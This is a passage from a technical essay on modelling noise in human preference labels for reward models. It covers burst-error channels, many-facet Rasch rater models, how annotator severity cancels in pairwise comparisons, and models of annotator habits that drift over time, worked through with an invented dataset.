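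Suppose the three settled anchor items are 17 labels apart in the week's 50, and the annotator gets all three wrong. Before the first, q is 10%. The first mistake raises it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.09), or 36%, but by the next anchor item it has fallen to 14%. The second mistake raises it to 45%, it falls to 16% before the third item, and the third mistake raises it to 49%. Three mistakes out of three therefore don't settle which state the annotator is in at that moment. If the same three items had come one after another, q would have risen from 10% to 36%, then 71%, then 90%.

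Placing the anchor items together gives clear evidence about one moment and almost none about the rest of the week. Spreading them out gives weak evidence about three moments, and nearly half of all bad spells would still fall between two of them unnoticed. Three items in 50 are too few for bad spells this short, but they would work much better for spells that last a whole afternoon.

Two refinements are easy to add. A backward pass through the same data lets later anchor items revise the estimate for earlier labels. This is possible because the team doesn't need an answer while the annotator is still working. The other refinement is to reset q to its long-run value after a night's sleep. The model counts labels rather than hours, so without a reset it treats Monday's last label and Tuesday's first as neighbours, which makes less sense.

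### Why memory can help

Gilbert notes that among all binary channels with the same error rate, the one without memory has the lowest capacity. Bursts therefore harm communication less than scattered flips do, because a receiver can predict which digits are likely to be wrong and discount them.

If the research team ignores the invented annotator's state, each label has a 14% chance of being flipped and provides 1 − H(0.14), or 0.42 bits. If the team always knew the state, the 90% of labels from the good state would each provide 1 − H(0.10), or 0.53 bits, and the rest would provide nothing, for an average of 0.9 × 0.53, or 0.48 bits per label. Over 500 labels, the team would get about 239 bits if it knew the state and 208 if it ignored it. Correctly identifying and discarding the 50 worthless labels would therefore raise what the team could learn by 15%.

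In practice the team would get only part of this gain. Knowing whether the previous label was a flip raises the 0.416 bits to just 0.423. Knowing the annotator's state at the previous label would raise it to 0.467. The channel's capacity lies between 0.423 and 0.467, because the receiver can infer more from a long record of past errors than from the last error alone, but less than from the state itself. Gilbert warns that the gain over a memoryless channel is slight unless bursts are long.

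The exact capacity is hard to compute. It equals one minus the entropy rate of the errors, which is the average uncertainty about each error given all the earlier ones. Gilbert could write this as a series because errors in his version occur only in the bad state, so each error reveals the state and makes everything before it irrelevant. This method fails when errors can also occur in the good state. Mushkin and Bar-David derived upper and lower bounds on the capacity of this general channel. *Fixed-Memory Capacity Bounds for the Gilbert-Elliott Channel* (Han and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2024) obtains tighter bounds by conditioning on a limited stretch of the past. In its numerical tests, a memory of one step already improved clearly on the earlier upper bound. *Coding for the Gilbert-Elliott Channel* (2024), by the same authors, shows that a mismatched decoder, which is built for a different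 channel from the real one, can achieve the older lower bound.

*Capacity, mutual information, and coding for finite-state markov channels* expresses the capacity of channels with any number of states in terms of the conditional probability of each state. For the invented annotator, that probability is q, which the forward algorithm computes.

Capacity describes infinitely long sequences, but 500 labels is a short sequence when bad spells are rare. *Dispersion of the Gilbert-Elliott Channel* shows that when the receiver knows the state, the speed of switching has no effect on capacity but affects how well a code of limited length performs. The invented annotator has only four or five bad spells in 500 labels. The number of labels in the bad state averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 29, so two annotators with identical parameters can easily produce data of very different quality.

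### Interleaving and shuffling

Most error-correcting codes can repair a few scattered errors but not a dozen in a row. Engineers deal with this by interleaving. The sender rearranges the digits before transmission and the receiver puts them back in order, so a burst on the line becomes isolated errors in many codewords. Gilbert describes a similar scheme in which several sources take turns on one line. With enough sources, consecutive digits from any one source are so far apart that their errors are nearly independent. Given the invented annotator's memory, a gap of 40 places is more than enough, because the correlation between errors falls to 0.002.

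Shuffling comparisons across people and days has the same effect. Suppose 25 comparisons concern doses of medicine, and all annotators share the invented annotator's parameters. If one person labels all 25 in a row, the expected number of flips is 3.5, with a standard deviation of 2.7. If 25 people label one each, the expected number is the same, but the standard deviation falls to 1.7. Shuffling doesn't change the total error in the dataset, but it makes one person's bad afternoon less likely to spoil what the reward model learns about doses.

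Shuffling also makes bursts easier to recognise. When each annotator sees the comparisons in a different random order, as in the Estonian project, a run of difficult items in one queue doesn't recur in another. If all annotators share one queue and flip the same ten labels in a row, difficult items may be the cause.

Shuffling can lose the order of the labels. A receiver can restore the original order of a message because it knows how the sender rearranged the digits. But if a preference dataset arrives in random order, without annotators' names or timestamps, nobody can recover the sequence in which people worked. The invented annotator's labels can then yield at most the 0.42 bits of the memoryless channel. Chatzigeorgiou and Savostyanov show that this loss has practical consequences in data networks. Their decoder accounts for the dependence between errors, and in simulations it recovered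 complete messages more often than a standard method that assumes independent errors. A team therefore benefits from shuffling the work before annotators see it and recording who labelled what and when.

Shuffling may also make annotators less careful. An annotator who judges 25 dosage questions in a row can look up the guidelines once and apply them throughout, while someone who sees a single dosage question between a poem and a piece of code may not bother to look them up. Shuffling also doesn't help with a mistake that everyone makes on the same comparison.

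### Error without stable statistics

The forward algorithm assumes that p, r and the two error rates stay fixed, but some disturbances happen too rarely for anyone to estimate their probability. For example, a software update might swap the two buttons for one afternoon, or an annotator might lend their account to a relative.

Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian introduced the arbitrarily varying channel for situations of this kind. It also has states, but they may change arbitrarily at every digit, and the model assigns them no probabilities. A code has to work for every possible sequence of states, which can be impossible. If every label may flip, no analysis of 500 labels that favour concise answers could tell whether they came from a faithful annotator whose instruction favours concise answers, or from one whose instruction favours long answers and whose labels all flipped.

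Limiting the number of flips makes guarantees possible. Suppose that at most 70 of the annotator's 500 labels are flips, again 14%, but that they may fall anywhere. In the worst case, they include all 25 comparisons about doses. In communication theory, the sender and receiver can protect against such cases by agreeing on a code at random, so that the pattern of flips can't depend on which code they chose. The guaranteed rate then returns to 1 − H(0.14), or 0.42 bits, the same as for independent flips.

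Random assignment of comparisons is the nearest equivalent in annotation. If the schedule does not depend on content, the afternoon with the swapped buttons affects a random sample of topics. The expected number of flips among the 25 comparisons about doses is then 3.5, even if all 70 flips happen in a row. This argument needs no model of how bursts start or end, but it does assume that the disturbance does not depend on content, which is often untrue for human annotators.

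### Where the analogy fails

Annotators make more errors on close comparisons than on obvious ones, but the channel models so far give both the same flip probability. A careful annotator might flip 2% of obvious comparisons and 40% of close ones, so eleven close comparisons in a row would look almost exactly like a bad spell. Teams tend to choose anchor items with clear answers, so an annotator's error rate on those items will understate their error rate on the rest. Real flips are also asymmetric. A tired annotator who picks the longer response whenever in doubt makes no mistakes when the longer response is right.

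Annotation also has no sender who can encode the message. Engineers approach a channel's capacity by adding carefully designed redundancy before transmission. The closest equivalent in annotation is to ask several people to label the same comparison. With independent flips at 14%, the majority of three annotators is wrong on 5.3% of comparisons, at three times the cost. The 18,000 ordinary comparisons in the invented dataset have only one label each, and a reward model can make up for this only to the extent that it can learn about one comparison from others like it. A figure such as 0.42 bits per label is therefore an upper limit that a reward model is unlikely to reach.

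The most serious difference is that the true labels are unknown. Suppose the software randomly decides which response appears first, and the dataset records only whether the annotator chose the first or the second. The true labels are then fair coin tosses. If flips occur independently of the true labels, the recorded labels are fair coin tosses too, whether the flips are scattered, clustered or absent, so no statistic computed from them can reveal a burst of such flips. A period of always clicking the first response would show up, because those flips do depend on the true label. To detect flips that don't, a team needs outside evidence of the correct labels, such as anchor items or second opinions.

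*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a survey written from the viewpoint of signal processing, treats a group of annotators as a channel with one unknown input and several noisy outputs. It compares learning from their labels to blind deconvolution, in which engineers must recover both the original signal and the distortion from distorted copies alone. This requires several labels for the same item. The survey covers models in which some items are harder than others. It also includes a hidden Markov model, but the hidden sequence in that model is the true labels, for material such as consecutive words in a sentence. Another model lets an annotator's answer depend on their previous answer as well as on the truth. This gives the model a short memory but no lasting bad state.

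No one seems to have published a fit of the Gilbert–Elliott channel to preference labels, so it is still unknown whether annotators' bad spells last for ten labels or a whole afternoon, or whether two states describe them at all.

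## Models of stable annotator habits

Some annotators are strict, or favor long answers, throughout a contract. The channel models describe these annotators poorly because they attribute errors to chance or to a temporary bad state. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, have worked on lasting habits for decades because exams should be marked fairly even when examiners differ. Most of their models describe scores rather than choices between two responses, and some of the habits disappear when annotators compare responses instead of scoring them.

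### Four habits

Severity is the habit of giving lower scores than others would give the same work, and leniency is the opposite. Centrality is the habit of scoring near the middle of the scale. Halo occurs when an overall impression or one striking feature decides the scores on criteria that should be judged separately, as when a summary gets a high mark for accuracy because it is fluent. Discrimination is how strongly an annotator's scores respond to real differences in quality.

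Severity is the most common of these habits, according to the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes's guide to analyzing language examinations. In one example, two examiners scored the same 21 German essays and disagreed on 16, with the same examiner giving the higher score every time. If each disagreement had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of such a one-sided result would be about one in 33,000.

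### The many-facet Rasch model

In the 1960s Georg Rasch modelled test results by setting the log-odds of a right answer equal to the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. The many-facet version adds the examiner. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to text written by language models. In its basic form, the model reads

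log( P(score k) / P(score k − 1) ) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − tₖ.

The left side is the log-odds of one score against the score just below it. θₙ is the quality of output n. δᵢ is the difficulty of criterion i (an "item" in psychometrics), and it is higher when good scores are harder to get on that criterion. ρⱼ is the severity of annotator j. The threshold tₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching score k from score k − 1, and in this form it is the same for every annotator. All four are in logits, the units of log-odds.

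Suppose annotators score summaries for factual accuracy as poor (1), fair (2), good (3) or excellent (4), with thresholds of −2, 0 and 2. One summary has a quality of 1.5, and the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5. A lenient annotator has a severity of −1 and a severe one +1. For the lenient annotator, quality minus difficulty minus severity is 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 2. Subtracting each threshold gives log-odds of 4, 2 and 0 for the three steps up the scale. Starting from 0 for the lowest score, the cumulative sums are 0, 4, 6 and 6. The probability of each score is the exponential of its cumulative sum divided by the total of all four exponentials. For the severe annotator, the log-odds of the three steps are 2, 0 and −2.

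| Annotator | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.1% | 6% | 47% | 47% | 3.4 |
| Severe | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% | 2.5 |

These values are made up, but a gap of two logits is not extreme. The Council of Europe guide analyses 18 examiners who specialised in German as a foreign language and had been trained and monitored by the test's organisers. Their severities spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the range among the 307 people they examined.

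*Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2021) models centrality by multiplying the thresholds by a separate number for each examiner. A number above 1 spreads the thresholds out, so the middle scores cover a wider range of quality. If the lenient annotator's number were 1.5, the thresholds would become −3, 0 and 3, and the chance of an "excellent" would fall from 47% to 24% with no change in severity. For the same 18 examiners, Eckes and Jin estimated values between 0.69 and 1.44. Accounting for centrality hardly changed the estimates of writing ability, which correlated at 0.997 with those from the severity-only model, but people moved by an average of four places in the ranking of 307, and one moved by 24.

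Neither equation has a term for halo. Eckes and Jin (2022) note that models of this family long lacked such a term, and they test a newer version that includes one.

### Why annotators have to overlap

If two vendors' annotators score entirely separate sets of outputs, low scores from one vendor could mean strict annotators or poor outputs. Adding 1 to the quality θ of every output at that vendor and 1 to the severity ρ of every annotator there leaves θ − ρ the same for every score, so the model predicts exactly the same data. Collecting more scores of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity.

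Shared outputs remove the ambiguity, even when they link two annotators only indirectly. If Anna and Ben rate some of the same outputs, and so do Ben and Carla, the model can compare Anna with Carla. In the German examination, most pairs of examiners had no essays in common, so one examiner scored two of the essays assigned to each of the other 17. Without that examiner, the panel would have split into three unlinked groups.

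Raw average scores cannot replace the model's estimates of severity. The model puts two of the 18 examiners 2.85 logits apart, although their average scores were 3.48 and 3.45 on a scale from 2 to 5, because the stricter one happened to receive better essays.

In the invented dataset, the anchor items provide the overlap, since everyone judges them. Random assignment also helps, because if each vendor receives a random sample of the material, average quality should be about the same at both, and a large difference in average scores then reflects the annotators. That inference fails if one vendor gets the medical questions and the other gets the poems.

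### A second look at OpenAI's summary ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish re-analysed scores that OpenAI had collected for an early project on training summarisers with human feedback. Fifteen trained annotators had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including human writers and a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences. The dataset contained 6,312 ratings for 639 articles.

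Annotators agreed only modestly on the 371 summaries that at least two of them had scored. Weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. The values are low partly because annotators gave so many 7s. They chose the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but chance alone would produce much of that agreement.

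Adjusting for annotators' severity and centrality changed the ranking. By raw averages, the best language model was T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human-written summaries. Another model trained on such summaries came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the others and above the human writers. Some of this change did not come from correcting for annotators' habits, because a statistical model without annotator terms had already moved one of the two into second place.

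Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say the ranking changed because lenient annotators had raised some systems' scores and harsh ones had lowered others'. That requires annotators to have been unevenly assigned across systems. But they also report that most annotators scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. If everyone had done so, the same mix of strict and lenient annotators would have scored every system, and severity alone could hardly have changed the order. Coverage must have been incomplete, since 6,312 ratings come to fewer than ten per article, but it is unclear whether it was uneven enough to explain the new ranking.

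A bigger concern is that the researchers fitted a separate model to each system's scores, after finding that they could not estimate a joint model with a term for the system. Each model therefore has its own zero point. If that zero is the average severity of the system's own annotators, the system's adjusted score still depends on who those annotators were, so the overlap problem remains.

Only about 6% of the summaries had a second annotator, if each of the 6,312 ratings is a set of four scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish acknowledge that many of the severity and centrality estimates for individual systems rest on small samples. The data also can't rule out halo, in which annotators let one impression decide all four scores. The four criteria were closely related (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency between them, averaged 0.85). The researchers take this as support for treating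 quality as a single quantity, but halo would produce the same pattern. They call the analysis a proof of concept, which seems right. It shows that a ranking can depend on how one treats the annotators, but it is weak evidence that the new ranking is better.

### When scores do not fit the model

The model also predicts how much each annotator's scores should vary. In the worked example, the severe annotator's average is 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so an "excellent" from that person would be more than two standard deviations above that average. If an analyst measures each score's deviation in standard deviations, squares it, and averages the squares for each annotator, the result should be close to 1. A much higher value suggests erratic scoring, and a much lower one suggests scores that are too predictable.

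Psychometricians disagree about what to do when a model fits the data poorly. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes the Rasch tradition, in which the data have to fit the model, and poor fit is information about the criteria, the annotators or the thing being measured. In one of its examples, 11,143 annotators answered ten questions about the hatefulness of online comments. One question, about genocide, originally had five answers, but annotators did not use them as an orderly scale. The project's researchers merged the five answers into two and did not change the model's equation.

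The simple model is this strict because, when it holds, the comparison between two outputs does not depend on which annotators scored them, and an output's total score contains all the information in the data about its quality. If annotators differ in discrimination, this is no longer true, because a score from a more discerning annotator should count for more.

Other psychometricians prefer to add parameters. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes a family of generalised models that let annotators differ in consistency, and questions the assumption that severity stays the same over time. The centrality term is another such addition. Eckes and Jin found that it improved the fit in both of their studies, even after a penalty for the extra parameters, though only slightly in the first.

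Adding parameters can help a reward model predict choices, but it can hide a fault that someone ought to fix. If half the annotators reward length and half punish it, a length term for each annotator will improve the predictions, but a Rasch analyst would ask why the instruction didn't say how to judge length.

A severity term cannot account for all of the misfit. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the many-facet model to scores that three experts and five crowd workers had given to 1,600 summaries on a five-point scale. After allowing for quality, severity, criterion and thresholds, the typical error was still 0.9 points. They also estimated quality from the scores of seven language models used as judges. Those estimates correlated at 0.69 with estimates from the three experts alone, but at only 0.41 with those from all eight people.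 The crowd workers' scores therefore seem to have differed from the experts' in more than severity, so subtracting each person's severity could not make the two groups interchangeable.

Models of raters also differ on what a second opinion adds. In *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, John Michael Linacre, who developed the many-facet model, contrasts two views of examiners. If they are independent experts, as his model assumes, each new score is new evidence about the work. If they are more like scoring machines that should all give the same "true" score, adding examiners establishes that score more firmly but reveals little else about the work. The hierarchical rater model takes the second view, modeling the true scores first and then each examiner's departures from them. Linacre objects that it treats the steps of a rating scale as equal distances and can predict scores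 above the top of the scale. But its view of examiners suits the invented dataset, where the written instruction is the standard. A hundred annotators could establish what the instruction requires without showing how much better one response is than the other.

### Why severity cancels in a comparison

Suppose an annotator privately passes or fails each of two responses to the same prompt. The log-odds of a pass are θ − ρ, leaving out the criterion and the threshold because they are the same for both. If the annotator passes exactly one response, the odds that it is A rather than B are

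P(A passes) · P(B fails) / ( P(B passes) · P(A fails) ) = e^(θ_A − ρ) / e^(θ_B − ρ) = e^(θ_A − θ_B).

The severity ρ has dropped out. What remains is the Bradley–Terry model, with quality in place of the reward model's score.

British examination researchers have long used comparisons for this reason. *Paired Comparison Methods* (2007) describes how judges compare examination scripts from different boards. Each script's wins and losses, together with the strength of its opponents, determine its place on a single scale. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, explain that a judge's bias does not matter if judges can perceive differences in quality and share criteria. Preference annotators may be unable to perceive those differences, or may not share criteria.

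Centrality also disappears, because a choice between two responses has no middle option. Both habits can return if the interface allows ties. If the two responses have qualities of 1 and 0, an annotator of severity 0 passes exactly one of them half the time. An annotator of severity 3 does so only 16% of the time, because they usually fail both responses, and they may well then report a tie. Centrality can also return when annotators rate how much better one response is, because some will nearly always answer "slightly".

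Severity has its full effect again when a team builds its pairs from different people's scores. Suppose responses A and B are both as good as the summary in the worked example, and the lenient annotator scores A while the severe one scores B. A scores higher 68% of the time, B scores higher 6% of the time, and the rest are ties. If the team drops the ties, 92% of the labels favour A, and a reward model would fit a score difference of 2.4 between two equally good responses.

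If assignment is random, such errors go in both directions and mostly add noise. They become directional when annotators' severity is linked to the kind of response, as when a lenient vendor scores all the output of the newest model. A team can avoid the problem by pairing only scores from the same person.

### What remains in a comparison

An annotator's impression of a response may depend on more than its quality. Suppose it equals bⱼ times the score r, plus cⱼ times some feature f such as length, minus the annotator's severity. Subtracting the impression of B from that of A removes the severity. With a term for the side of the screen, where A is the response on the left, the model becomes

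log-odds that annotator j prefers A = aⱼ + bⱼ[r(A) − r(B)] + cⱼ[f(A) − f(B)].

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model is the case where a and c are zero and b is one for everybody. (This b has nothing to do with the error rate of a bad state.)

To see what each term does, suppose A's score is 1 higher than B's and B is 200 words longer than A. If f measures length in hundreds of words, f(A) − f(B) is −2. An annotator who follows the ordinary model chooses A 73% of the time. The values of a, b and c below are made up, and each example changes only one of them.

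A side preference of a = 0.5 raises the figure to 82% when A is on the left and lowers it to 62% when A is on the right. If the software places responses at random, the average is 72%, so the habit does very little harm. If the newest model's response always appears on the left, the same habit causes a directional error in that model's favour.

With b = 0.4, the annotator chooses A only 60% of the time. Low discrimination pulls the fitted scores closer together without favouring either response. Unlike in the channel models, errors now concentrate on close comparisons. With b = 1, an annotator picks the lower-scoring response 43% of the time when the scores differ by 0.3, but only 5% of the time when they differ by 3. A negative b would describe someone who has misread the instruction and consistently chooses the worse response.

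The feature weight can reverse a choice. With c = 0.6, the log-odds become 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the annotator chooses A only 45% of the time although A is better. The Council of Europe guide reports that trained, experienced examiners also weighted features differently. Some gave most weight to vocabulary and syntax, others to correctness or fluency. This term may also include halo, if one striking feature determines which response seems better overall.

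Each annotator in the invented dataset provides enough labels to estimate a large habit. If the scores were already known, 500 typical labels would give a standard error of about 0.1 for the side preference, so a value of 0.5 would be easy to detect. In practice, the scores must be estimated from the same labels, so the results again depend on overlap between annotators. For example, an annotator who received only close comparisons would look undiscerning.

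Labels alone can't identify the average length preference, however many there are. Adding k · f to the score of every response and subtracting bⱼ · k from each annotator's cⱼ leaves all the predicted choices the same. The labels can therefore show that one annotator likes length more than another does, but not whether the whole group likes it too much. If the model sets the average of c to zero, any taste that the annotators share becomes part of the reward. Separating that taste from the reward requires outside evidence, such as anchor items where the instruction clearly favours the shorter response.

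### Evidence that the effects can be small

Large testing companies employ many career examiners, whom they train and calibrate carefully. Research shows that large rater effects are uncommon in such pools, according to Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish. A few erratic examiners make the scores less reliable but don't shift them in a particular direction, because nearly everyone else follows the scoring guide. For this, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite *Accounting for Rater Effects With the Hierarchical Rater Model Framework* (Nieto and Casabianca, 2019). Its abstract also reports a "major improvement in scores" from modelling rater effects. Both can be true, because the model covers inconsistency as well as severity.

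Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compares human and language-model scores for 1,400 English school essays. The scores from two trained human raters differed by only about 1% of the scale on average, while those from eleven language models differed by 15–33% from the most lenient to the most severe. The human figure may understate the differences between individual raters. If many people contributed to each of the two sets of human scores, their individual severities would largely have averaged out.

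Training doesn't guarantee agreement, as the spread of 4.64 logits among the 18 German examiners shows. Preference annotators may differ more than career examiners do. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that AI developers often hire through crowdsourcing platforms or for temporary projects, and that the resulting pools may be smaller, less trained and less motivated. In a small pool, two or three people with strong habits can affect a large share of the labels.

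But most of the evidence on both sides is about severity, which matters least when annotators compare two responses. Examiners whose average scores agree to within 1% could still all give too much credit for length.

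## Models of annotators whose habits change

The last model of a comparison gave each annotator three fixed habits: a preference for one side of the screen (a), a degree of discrimination (b) and a weight on some feature such as length (c). Adding an index for time lets these habits change. For annotator j in week t, the model becomes

log-odds of preferring A = aⱼₜ + bⱼₜ[r(A) − r(B)] + cⱼₜ[f(A) − f(B)].

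In the invented dataset, each annotator now has thirty parameters instead of three, with only 50 labels to estimate each week's parameters. If 500 labels give a standard error of 0.1 for the side preference, 50 labels give about 0.32. A fairly strong side preference of 0.5 would then be hard to distinguish from none.

Models of changing habits make an assumption about how a habit changes from one week, or one item, to the next. Most come from research on scores, where the habit of interest is severity. Severity cancels in a comparison, but the same assumptions about change can apply to habits that don't cancel.

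### Severity as a random walk

Older models of drift in examinations took one of two approaches, according to Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*. Some estimated a single time effect averaged over all raters, which hides individual drift. Others estimated a separate severity for every rater in every period and treated these values as unrelated, although a rater who is strict on Monday is usually strict on Tuesday too. Uto instead assumes that

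severity in this period = severity in the previous period + a random step.

The steps follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation σⱼ that differs between raters. σⱼ is near zero for a stable rater and larger for one who drifts more. A prior distribution keeps the steps small unless the data support larger ones. With Uto's default setting, the median σⱼ is about 0.14, on a scale where examinees' abilities have a standard deviation of 1.

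To test the model, Uto had ten people score the same 134 essays over four days. Uto told another three to drift on purpose: one to become stricter each day, one to become more lenient, and one to go up and down. The model's estimate of σⱼ was large for all three, and for one ordinary rater whose severity had changed every day. Three other ordinary raters drifted over part of the period, and the remaining six were stable or nearly stable.

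In simulations, modelling a rater's severity as a random walk gave more accurate estimates than treating severities at different times as unrelated, and the advantage was larger when fewer raters scored each essay. That is encouraging for preference data, where most comparisons have a single label. But Uto generated the simulated severities from a random walk, which favours the random-walk model.

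The same idea improves estimates of the side preference. Suppose the preference typically changes by 0.1 a week. Combining each week's labels with the earlier ones reduces the standard error in week ten from 0.32 to about 0.16. The estimate for week five can also use later labels, which reduces its standard error to about 0.13.

The drawback is that the running estimate responds slowly to sudden changes. If a new screen layout removes the side preference overnight, the estimate moves only 27% of the way to the new value in the first week and about 60% by the third. A model that switches abruptly between states, like the burst channels, would suit that case better.

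### Practice and the previous item

A random walk has no preferred direction, but people may improve with practice and then tire. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* therefore lets discrimination follow a smooth curve over the sequence of items:

log(discrimination) = a part for the criterion + a part for the annotator + ν(t).

Here t is the item's position in the annotator's queue. The curve ν(t) is a spline, a sum of overlapping bumps. The model estimates the heights of the bumps, with a penalty for sharp bends in the curve. The curve can rise, level off and fall without the analyst choosing its shape in advance. All annotators share the same curve.

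The model also lets the previous item influence severity. On average,

extra severity towards the current item = hⱼ × quality of the previous item.

After a good item, an annotator with a positive hⱼ becomes stricter, as if comparing the next item with it, while one with a negative hⱼ becomes more lenient. If two annotators have just judged the same item, it affects how both judge the next one. They agree more on that next item if they react in the same way, and less if they react in opposite ways.

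In the main application, each participant smelled ten odours at home and rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible each one was. The researchers analysed a random sample of 100 participants, who together rated 58 odours. Discrimination was about 14% below average for the first odour, rose to 10% above average around the eighth or ninth, and fell to 5% above average at the tenth.

An equal change among preference annotators would have a modest effect. If one response scored 1 point higher than the other, annotators would choose it 70% of the time at the start and 75% at the peak. Ten odours also cover only the start of a session, so the curve can't show whether people tire over an afternoon or a six-week contract.

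The evidence that the previous odour had an influence is weaker. Some participants had estimates of hⱼ above 1 or below −1, which would be very strong effects, but their 95% intervals included zero. Ten odours give only nine transitions per person, so wide intervals are unsurprising.

Adding both time effects improved the fit only slightly. The researchers compared models by WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new ratings, where lower is better. A standard model scored 11,159. Adding terms that don't depend on order, such as an individual's particular reaction to a particular odour, reduced this to 9,660, and adding the time effects reduced it to 9,646. Under a different assumption about how the odours' qualities are distributed, the model with time effects scored 9,668, slightly worse than the one without them.

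In a second application, five experts scored 30 dental students on recorded interviews with patients. The dataset didn't record the order in which the experts had worked, so the researchers used the order of the entries in the file. The interval for hⱼ included zero for every expert. This could mean that the previous student had no influence, or that the file order was wrong and the model tested for the influence of the wrong student.

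Simulations suggest that allowing for time effects reduces accuracy only slightly when raters don't change. The dynamic model's error in estimating quality was 15–19% lower than that of the same model without time effects when the simulated raters changed over time, and 2–5% higher when they didn't. However, each simulated rater gave 30 scores to every person they assessed, while a preference annotator gives one label per comparison. The curve was also least certain near the end of the sequence, where fatigue would be most likely to appear.

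In a comparison, the previous item matters only if it changes what the annotator pays attention to, such as length. As a made-up example, suppose that the length weight c falls by 0.1 for every hundred words the previous responses ran over the usual length. After a pair that ran 300 words over, an annotator who was indifferent to length has c = −0.3 per hundred words. If the next two responses are equally good but one is 200 words longer, the annotator chooses the shorter one 65% of the time. None of the studies above tested such an effect.

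The shared curve is also a limitation, since one annotator may tire while another is still learning. The researchers note that estimating a separate curve for each annotator would require many more items, and that sudden changes require a different kind of model.

### Tracking accuracy one label at a time

Crowdsourcing researchers modeled annotators whose accuracy changes so they could decide whom to ask for the next label. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, estimated each annotator's current accuracy after every step and used the estimates to choose whom to ask next. Their method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It uses a particle filter, which represents uncertainty about an annotator's accuracy with a set of weighted guesses, or particles.

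A simplified update with made-up values shows how this works. Suppose the filter has four equally weighted guesses about an annotator: 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Their average is 75%. Accuracy may have changed since the last label, so the filter first moves each guess by a small random step. The annotator then disagrees with a colleague who is right 80% of the time. If the two make mistakes independently, an annotator with accuracy p disagrees with this colleague with probability

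0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p.

The filter weights each guess by this probability and rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

| Old guess | After the random step | Probability of disagreement | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.452 | 32% |
| 70% | 73% | 0.362 | 26% |
| 80% | 79% | 0.326 | 23% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.260 | 19% |

The weighted average falls from 75% to 73%. The drop is smaller than the fall to 70% that a wrong answer to a settled anchor item would have caused, because the colleague might have been the one who was wrong. The filter then draws a new set of guesses in proportion to the weights, so that poor guesses gradually disappear, and waits for the next label. Real filters use hundreds or thousands of particles.

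The colleague's 80% is usually an estimate too. If both annotators believe the same falsehood, they will agree on items that involve it, and the filter will raise its estimate of both.

Donmez and colleagues report that their method tracked accuracy well and predicted true labels better than a majority vote of all annotators, while asking for fewer labels. But according to Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, the evidence came entirely from simulation. They also object to the random walk behind the method, because real workers' errors followed more varied patterns. In their own model, the log-odds x of a correct label follow

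xₜ = u + φxₜ₋₁ + random noise.

The random walk is the special case with u = 0 and φ = 1. If φ is between 0 and 1, the annotator tends to return to a usual level of u/(1 − φ). For example, with u = 0.1 and φ = 0.9, an annotator who starts at x = −1 is right 27% of the time at first. Without noise, their accuracy passes 50% at the seventh label and levels off at 73%. With a negative φ, right and wrong answers tend to alternate. A φ below 1 suits temporary lapses, while the random walk suits lasting drift because it has no usual level to return to.

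Jung and colleagues tested the model on crowd workers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. They fitted it to each worker's first ten labels and predicted, one at a time, whether the later ones would be right. For all but seven workers, the model's predictions scored better than predictions based on the worker's accuracy to date, on a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

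They then used the predictions to improve the labels, which raised accuracy from 59% to 79%. Part of this gain may come from avoiding hard cases, because the model skipped labels when its predictions were uncertain. Predictions based on accuracy to date reached 71% with the same skipping rule, which is a fairer baseline than 59%.

This model needs to know whether each earlier label was right, but anyone who knew that would not need to collect the labels. Jung and Lease (2015), in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, therefore asked how best to use a small number of known answers. They studied 49 workers, who had given 134 labels each on average. With 15 known answers, the model correctly predicted whether a worker's next label would be right in 56.1% of cases when all the known answers came at the start, and in 58.6% when ten came at the start and five were spread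 over the remaining labels. With 25 known answers, the two arrangements did about equally well. Spreading out the known answers helped most with workers whose pattern of errors kept changing.

Using the unchecked labels as well, with less weight on older evidence, raised the figure from 58.6% to 61.8%. When every answer was known, it was 80.7%.

In the invented dataset, 30 of each annotator's 500 labels are for anchor items with settled answers. That is only 6%, compared with about 11% when the workers had 15 known answers, so it seems sensible to spread the anchor items over the weeks. Anchor items from week one alone couldn't reveal a later decline.

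### Why shared drift can be invisible

All these models can have trouble when every annotator changes in the same way, because the labels may look exactly as they would if the responses had changed instead.

The proof works like the one for two vendors whose annotators share no outputs, with weeks in place of vendors. Suppose each week brings new responses, and a score depends on θᵢ − ρⱼₜ, the quality of response i minus the severity of annotator j in week t. Choose any number dₜ for each week. Add it to the severity of every annotator in that week and to the quality of every response they judge. Then

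(θᵢ + dₜ) − (ρⱼₜ + dₜ) = θᵢ − ρⱼₜ.

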